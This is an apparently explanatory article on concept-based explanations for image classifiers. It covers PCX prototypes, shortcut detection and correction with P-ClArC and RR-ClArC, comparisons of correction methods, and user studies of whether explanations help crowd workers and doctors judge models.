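Somebody found the safe by looking closely at one photograph. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), which sorts all of a class's training predictions into a few typical patterns, or prototypes. PCX represents each prediction as a list of channel relevances, $\nu$, as in the clustering of car detections from drone images. It then fits a Gaussian mixture model to these lists, describing them as a few overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread. Each cluster is a prototype, and the training image closest to its average illustrates it.

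The mixture assigns each list of relevances the probability density

$$p(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i, \Sigma_i),$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of cluster $i$, $\mu_i$ its average and $\Sigma_i$ its covariance matrix. A low value of $\log p(\nu)$ marks an unusual prediction. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ shows which channels the network used more or less than is typical for that cluster. For one photograph of a flamingo, "water" had 2 percentage points more relevance than in the closest prototype and "red colour" had 3 points less. The bird was paler than most flamingos and had more water around it.

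The method found two shortcuts for the class "carton". The most relevant channel in the class's prototype responded to a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. A cluster of photographs of cats sitting in cartons lay far from the prototype, and for these the network used cat features as evidence of a carton.

These two cases require different searches. The cats were among the outliers, where most users would look for problems. A warning based on low probability would miss the watermark, because a shortcut shared by much of the training data counts as normal, so someone also has to inspect the prototypes.

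Prototypes from other classes revealed more faults in ImageNet. Dogs appeared with tennis balls, and lynxes behind fences. Some images were mislabeled, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat". The class "Windsor tie" contained so many low-resolution pictures that the network had learned to associate blur with ties.

Dreyer and colleagues also compared clusters built from relevance with clusters built from activation, using groups of eight related animal classes and three networks.

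| Test | LRP relevance, epsilon rule | Maximum activation | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images assigned to the correct class | 56–71% | 28–40% | 12.5% |
| AUC for detecting images of other classes | 0.71–0.83 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.5 |

Clusters built from activation were more stable when the researchers changed the training images, but they separated the classes much less well.

In another test, the networks trained to classify birds received images of unrelated things. PCX recognised these as foreign with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the best of three established methods. For networks trained on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, one of the established methods did slightly better than PCX. None of these tests measures how many shortcuts PCX finds or misses. The evidence that it can find them consists of examples such as the cartons.

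The method also needs a lot of data. For a layer with 512 channels, each covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate, but an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few images, and that the user has to choose the number of clusters.

### Suppressing an artifact along its CAV

Once someone has identified the artifact, they can compute a CAV for it and use the vector to correct the network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes two such corrections, both of which start with images labelled by whether they contain the artifact.

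The first, P-ClArC, inserts a step after the chosen layer that gives every image the same coordinate along the CAV:

$$a' = a - (v\cdot a)\,v + (v\cdot z)\,v .$$

Here $a$ is the image's activation, $v$ is the artifact's CAV with length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the artifact. Later layers can no longer use this coordinate to detect the artifact. Retraining is optional, but it must leave the earlier layers unchanged. Otherwise they might start to represent the artifact in a new direction that the correction doesn't affect.

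P-ClArC changes the activations for all classes, so for a concept like channel 361's white strokes, it would suppress the puma's whiskers as well as the watermark.

The second correction, RR-ClArC, can target selected classes. It retrains the network with an added penalty on sensitivity to the artifact:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a [\,m\cdot h(a)\,]\cdot v\big)^2 .$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $h(a)$ is the list of class logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $m$ contains one weight per class. Setting the weight to 1 for "safe" and 0 for "puma" would penalise the use of white strokes only for safes.

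After the correction, accuracy on a test set in which every image has the artifact shows whether the network still relies on the shortcut, and accuracy on a test set in which no image has it shows whether the correction damaged anything else. An ordinary test set can't show whether the network still relies on the shortcut, because the artifact usually predicts the label there just as it did in training.

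### Why the choice of vector matters

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The first is 2 if the image shows a safe and 0 if it shows a cupboard. The second is 2 if the image has a watermark and 0 otherwise. The "safe" logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, so the network relies more on the watermark than on the safe.

The correct CAV for the watermark is (0, 1). But suppose three quarters of the watermarked examples show safes and all the clean examples show cupboards. The difference of means is then (1.5, 2), or (0.6, 0.8) after scaling to length 1. The clean examples average (0, 0), so P-ClArC sets the coordinate along this vector to zero.

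| Image | Logit before correction | After, with (0, 1) | After, with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean safe | 2 | 2 | −0.64 |
| Clean cupboard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarked cupboard | 4 | 0 | 0.48 |

The correct vector fixes the watermarked cupboard's score without changing the scores of the clean images. The tilted vector removes part of the evidence for a safe, so the clean safe scores lowest. It also leaves some of the watermark in place. Delzer and Bender advise taking both sets of examples from the same class, which would give the vector (0, 1) here.

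Like Pahde and colleagues in their timestamp tests, Delzer and Bender found that computing the vector as a difference of means usually gave a better correction than using SVM weights. For a network that classifies ovarian follicles, P-ClArC with an SVM vector reached an accuracy of 76.6%, averaged over groups of images. It would have reached 81.1% with the difference of means and otherwise identical settings.

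Erogullari and colleagues tested whether perpendicular vectors reduce the damage. They added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits of people with blond hair and 0.5% of the others, then trained a VGG16 to recognise blond hair. They also put a white box in half of the portraits with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the timestamp's CAV would partly represent the box.

The uncorrected network did poorly when every test image had a timestamp. P-ClArC with the ordinary vector improved this only slightly and significantly reduced accuracy on clean images. With the perpendicular vector, the network did well on both test sets. Heatmaps for the perpendicular vector concentrated on the timestamp, while those for the ordinary vector also highlighted the box.

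The box may not have been the main cause of the damage. If about 15% of the portraits show blond hair, then about 93% of those with a timestamp do. A vector computed from the whole dataset would therefore tend to represent blond hair too, and suppressing it would remove the feature the network needs. Computing the vector from examples of only one class would avoid this without making any vectors perpendicular. Erogullari and colleagues did not report a comparison with this approach, so their result shows that perpendicular vectors help, but not that they are necessary.

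### Comparing the corrections when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender re-implemented P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and three other corrections, and applied all five to the same networks. The other three don't use CAVs:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
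- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) edits images until the network changes its prediction. A teacher then judges whether the correct label really changed. If it did not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

A group is a combination of class and shortcut, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Four of the five tasks had two versions and the fifth had one, making nine datasets. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, it appeared in half the images of one class and was rare in the other. The eight datasets from the two-version tasks had only 800 training and 200 validation images each, so their rarest groups had eight training and two validation images.

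The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, in percent, when the researchers supplied the correct group labels. For tasks with two versions, it shows the symmetric one.

| Task (shortcut) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling (strength of a watermark) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
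| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue (colour cast of each hospital's images) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle (its size) | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Average over all nine datasets | 64.7 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 78.9 | 84.1 |

A score near 50 means the network classified the common groups correctly and the rare ones incorrectly. Both CAV methods did better on average than DFR and Group DRO, and P-ClArC improved the average on every dataset. The gains were small for blond hair, where the shortcut was gender. Gender shows in many features of a face, and a single direction computed from a few rare examples may not capture it.

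CFKD did best overall, but it had the advantage of a teacher network trained on balanced data. This teacher stood in for a human expert and passed information from unbiased images to the corrected network. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. On the asymmetric tumour data, CFKD did not improve average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

DFR was at a disadvantage because its inventors recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, and Delzer and Bender had none to spare. On most datasets they used 32 of the original training images instead. The network usually classified these almost perfectly already, so it could learn little more from them.

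Finding the shortcut without labels worked much less well. Delzer and Bender computed attribution maps with CRP and applied Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the maps to reveal different ways of reaching a prediction. SpRAy produced usable group labels for only five of the nine datasets, and nearly perfect ones only for the squares. Automatic clustering almost always failed, so the researchers had to outline clusters by hand.

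Sometimes SpRAy clustered the images by a feature other than the shortcut. Some tumour images had a black bar, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by colour cast. It grouped the portraits by background colour instead of by gender. The researchers could see that these clusters were wrong because they already knew what the shortcut was, which someone investigating an unfamiliar network would not know.

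With SpRAy's labels, P-ClArC still improved average accuracy on all five datasets. RR-ClArC was less reliable, scoring 68.8% on the follicle dataset, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%.

Choosing the settings was the other major difficulty. When a rare group has two validation images, classifying one more of them correctly raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, so a large search can pick a network that got one image right by luck. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric portraits, a correction after the first layer scored best on the validation images, but a correction after the sixth did best on the test images. RR-ClArC has more settings, and small changes to them had large effects. Collecting more images of the rare groups would help a practitioner more than a longer search.

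The study used only ResNet-18s with two classes and one known shortcut. It therefore does not test whether RR-ClArC can correct selected classes, which the case of the safe and the puma requires.

### Readiness for use in pathology

Hospital-specific colour casts are a practical concern in computational pathology, which uses software to analyse digitised tissue slides. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, August 2026) offers recommendations for the field based on more than 100 studies.

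Innani and colleagues recommend TCAV, among other methods, for explaining a model's decisions in terms pathologists use, such as necrosis or gland structure. They say it is underused because it needs concept labels from experts, who are expensive and often disagree. A model's version of a concept such as "stroma", the supporting tissue around a tumour, may also differ from the clinical definition. They therefore advise comparing the regions a model associates with a concept against expert annotations, and repeating the test at several institutions.

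Their list of methods includes LRP but not CRP. They recommend LRP for measuring how much each part of a slide contributed to a prediction, but say that its use remains limited to research. Detailed methods of this kind can take hours per slide. They also want researchers to alter a highlighted region and measure the effect before claiming that the region drives the output. They prefer blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a blank patch doesn't resemble anything in a real slide.

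Regulators in the United States and Europe don't yet specify how much evidence of this kind a developer must provide. Innani and colleagues propose requiring several explanation methods and tests across hospitals for high-risk uses. However, a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed performance and generalisability as requirements for AI-based biomarkers, and explainability only as a recommendation.

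## Whether people judge models better with concept explanations

To correct a shortcut, someone first has to recognize from an explanation that the network relies on it. Achtibat and colleagues tested how well people do this with CRP and with four kinds of ordinary heatmap.

### Spotting a black border

The researchers fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks on photographs. For the first network, they added a thick black border only to photographs from 30 randomly chosen classes, which encouraged the network to use the border as evidence. For the second, they added the border to every photograph, so it carried no information about the class.

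Every photograph in the study had a border. Cropping it out lowered the first network's logit by at least 20%, and by 31% on average. The second network's logit changed by less than 2%.

The 125 participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each method, 25 were randomly assigned. Each participant saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and answered whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

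With CRP, participants recognised an influence in 89.1% of cases and its absence in 72.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, the best of the heatmaps, and 53.7% and 49.7% for Integrated Gradients.

| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference samples | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
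| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

The clarity ratings were almost the reverse of the accuracy results. Participants rated CRP least clear, perhaps because it gave them more to take in, and rated the two least accurate methods clearest. A developer who chose the method users found clearest would therefore have chosen one of the two least accurate. The Integrated Gradients group was the least accurate and the most confident, although it was less than one point more confident than the CRP group.

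CRP's lead in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is uncertain. The other groups saw a single heatmap, while the CRP group saw four concepts, each with its own heatmap, masked reference samples and a suggested text label. The researchers generated the labels with software and edited them where they thought it necessary. If a label mentioned a dark edge, a participant could have answered without studying the heatmap. Testing CRP without labels would show how much the labels helped.

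The participants also knew which artifact to look for, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar network might never think to check for a border. Asking about the border may have encouraged people to answer yes, since every group was better at recognising when it influenced the model than when it didn't. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge and differences in the participants' training may have affected the results. The participants were not experts, and the study left out borderline cases in which the border had a small effect.

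Half of the explanations came from the network that used the border, but a real shortcut may affect far fewer predictions. Suppose it affects 50 out of 1,000. At the rates in this study, people using CRP would correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 260 others, so one flag in seven would be right. With Grad-CAM, one in thirteen would be right. CRP would still be the better tool, but each flag would need a further test, such as cropping out the border.

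### Reading heatmaps in the caption experiment

Kim and colleagues ran an earlier study with 50 crowd workers, using their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They used two kinds of saliency map to explain two of their networks, one trained with correct captions and the other with the noisiest captions.

Each worker saw maps for only one network. For each class and type of map, they looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one type of map led workers to the correct answer, the other type did not.

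The workers in this study saw saliency maps and no TCAV explanations. The researchers computed TCAV scores themselves and compared the workers' ratings with them. The result is therefore evidence against those saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people understand TCAV. People given correct scores for the picture and the caption could probably say which was higher, but it would be harder to tell whether they knew what the scores meant. They might, for example, take a score of 0.9 for stripes to mean that stripes supply 90% of the zebra logit.

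### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who also studied how the choice of dataset affects CAVs, tested explanations that add up the weights of the concepts in a photograph. In one example, grass adds 2.61 to the score for "golf course", sky adds 1.85 and a building subtracts 1.94. A constant of 3.71 is added to every score, so a photograph with grass and sky but none of the other listed concepts scores 8.17.

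Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photograph, and the scores for four types of scene updated with each tick. They then guessed which scene the model had predicted. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would give the model's prediction the highest score. Of the 125 crowd workers, 50 had explanations with 32 concepts, 25 had 16 concepts, 25 had 8 concepts and 25 had none. Those without concepts saw ten example photographs for each scene instead.

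| Explanation | Concepts found, of those present | Median time per photograph | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing would identify the prediction 25% of the time. For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the participants' ticks gave the right scene the highest score, so every error came from wrong ticks. Results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts had little or no advantage over examples.

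The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, but they base this limit mainly on people's preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the model, then chose the number they liked best. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, 12% chose 4 and 6% chose 64, so almost three quarters preferred 16 or fewer.

The performance results support a stricter limit on the number of concepts, at least for this task. Increasing the number from 8 to 32 more than doubled the time people took and did not help them identify the prediction. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that developers looking for faults may accept a more complicated explanation if it matches the model more closely. The limit may also differ for CRP, whose users have to interpret channels instead of finding named concepts in the photograph.

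### Studies with doctors

Doctors can examine an image themselves, so an explanation should help them decide when to overrule the model. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 skin photographs each, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles. The dermatologists first saw the photographs with only the model's prediction, then saw them again with an explanation that named a skin feature and marked its location. The model had learned these features from dermatologists' annotations, so the study did not test CAVs or CRP.

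Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. Each photograph counted for 6.25 percentage points, so dermatologists classified a little under half a photograph more correctly on average. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. In a subgroup of 25 who used dedicated eye-tracking equipment, it rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. The gain did not vary with experience.

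Some of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs a second time, because the explanations always came in the second phase. Chanda and colleagues think this unlikely, since studies of radiology images suggest that doctors remember them poorly. A control group that saw the photographs twice with only the predictions would have shown whether it did.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Dermatologists in that study saw every explanation the model produced, including doubtful ones, whereas participants in the 2025 study saw only the most confident ones. The extra explanations may have confused the dermatologists. But the later study also used a more accurate model and gave participants fewer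 other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing fewer explanations.

Few studies have tested CRP or TCAV with doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Six used concept-based methods, including three with TCAV and one with CRP. In the CRP study, the five participants, all gastroenterologists, preferred concept explanations to gradient-based heatmaps.

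In another TCAV study, seven radiologists reported understanding a model for prostate scans better and scored the scans more accurately. In two studies of heatmaps for prostate scans, with ten radiologists each, one group found the heatmaps hard to interpret and the other did not detect lesions more accurately. The studies' designs differed too much for a direct comparison. In the largest concept-based study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of ultrasound images useful in about three quarters of cases, but this does not show that their decisions improved.

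Ud Din and colleagues conclude that concept-based methods support clinical decisions more reliably than heatmaps do. Their evidence is thin because most of the concept studies were small. They also rate most of the 51 studies at high risk of bias, largely because of small samples.

Several studies found that a model's predictions helped people but its explanations added little. In one that Ud Din and colleagues describe, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well. The last increase was not significant. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of models that compare images with learned typical examples, describes a similar result from a study by Nicolson and others, in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound scans. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw a model's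 predictions, but adding its explanations did not reduce it significantly further. The explanations made the clinicians more confident, and some did worse with them than without.

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In a study of six clinicians covered by Ud Din and colleagues, concept scores and typical examples raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In a larger experiment, 92 radiologists were no less likely to follow wrong suggestions when shown heatmaps, with or without numerical attributes. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation algorithm was not the cause.

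### Choosing what to show and what to ask

Four or five concepts are a sensible start for a non-expert. Achtibat and colleagues showed four in the border study. When Kůr and colleagues had volunteers rate text generated from CRP output, 92% of answers called the explanation of the top concept useful, compared with 56–58% for each of the next four. An auditor needs to look at more concepts, because a shortcut may not be among the strongest channels. In one high layer of VGG-16, switching off the 14 most relevant channels lowered the model's output by 85% on average, so about 14 channels is a reasonable number to inspect.

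When CRP shows reference images with a label, users can check one against the other. The images take time to study, though, and may have contributed to CRP's low clarity rating. For a CAV, users can check the concept's name against the images that score highest along the vector. The pregnancy study suggests that images alone may not improve decisions. But Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 16 clinicians in which showing similar cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

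The question to ask users depends on what the explanation is for. If they are looking for shortcuts, a good first question is what the network relied on, asked before anyone mentions a suspected artifact. They can then judge whether a particular artifact mattered, in some cases where it did and some where it did not. Reporting both missed shortcuts and false alarms matters, because people who always answer yes would find every shortcut.

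If the users are doctors, the test should measure their diagnoses. One group should see the model's predictions without explanations, so that the benefit of the predictions isn't credited to the explanations. The test also needs enough wrong predictions to show whether doctors overrule them. Ratings of clarity and trust can help improve the presentation, but in the border study they would have favoured the wrong method.
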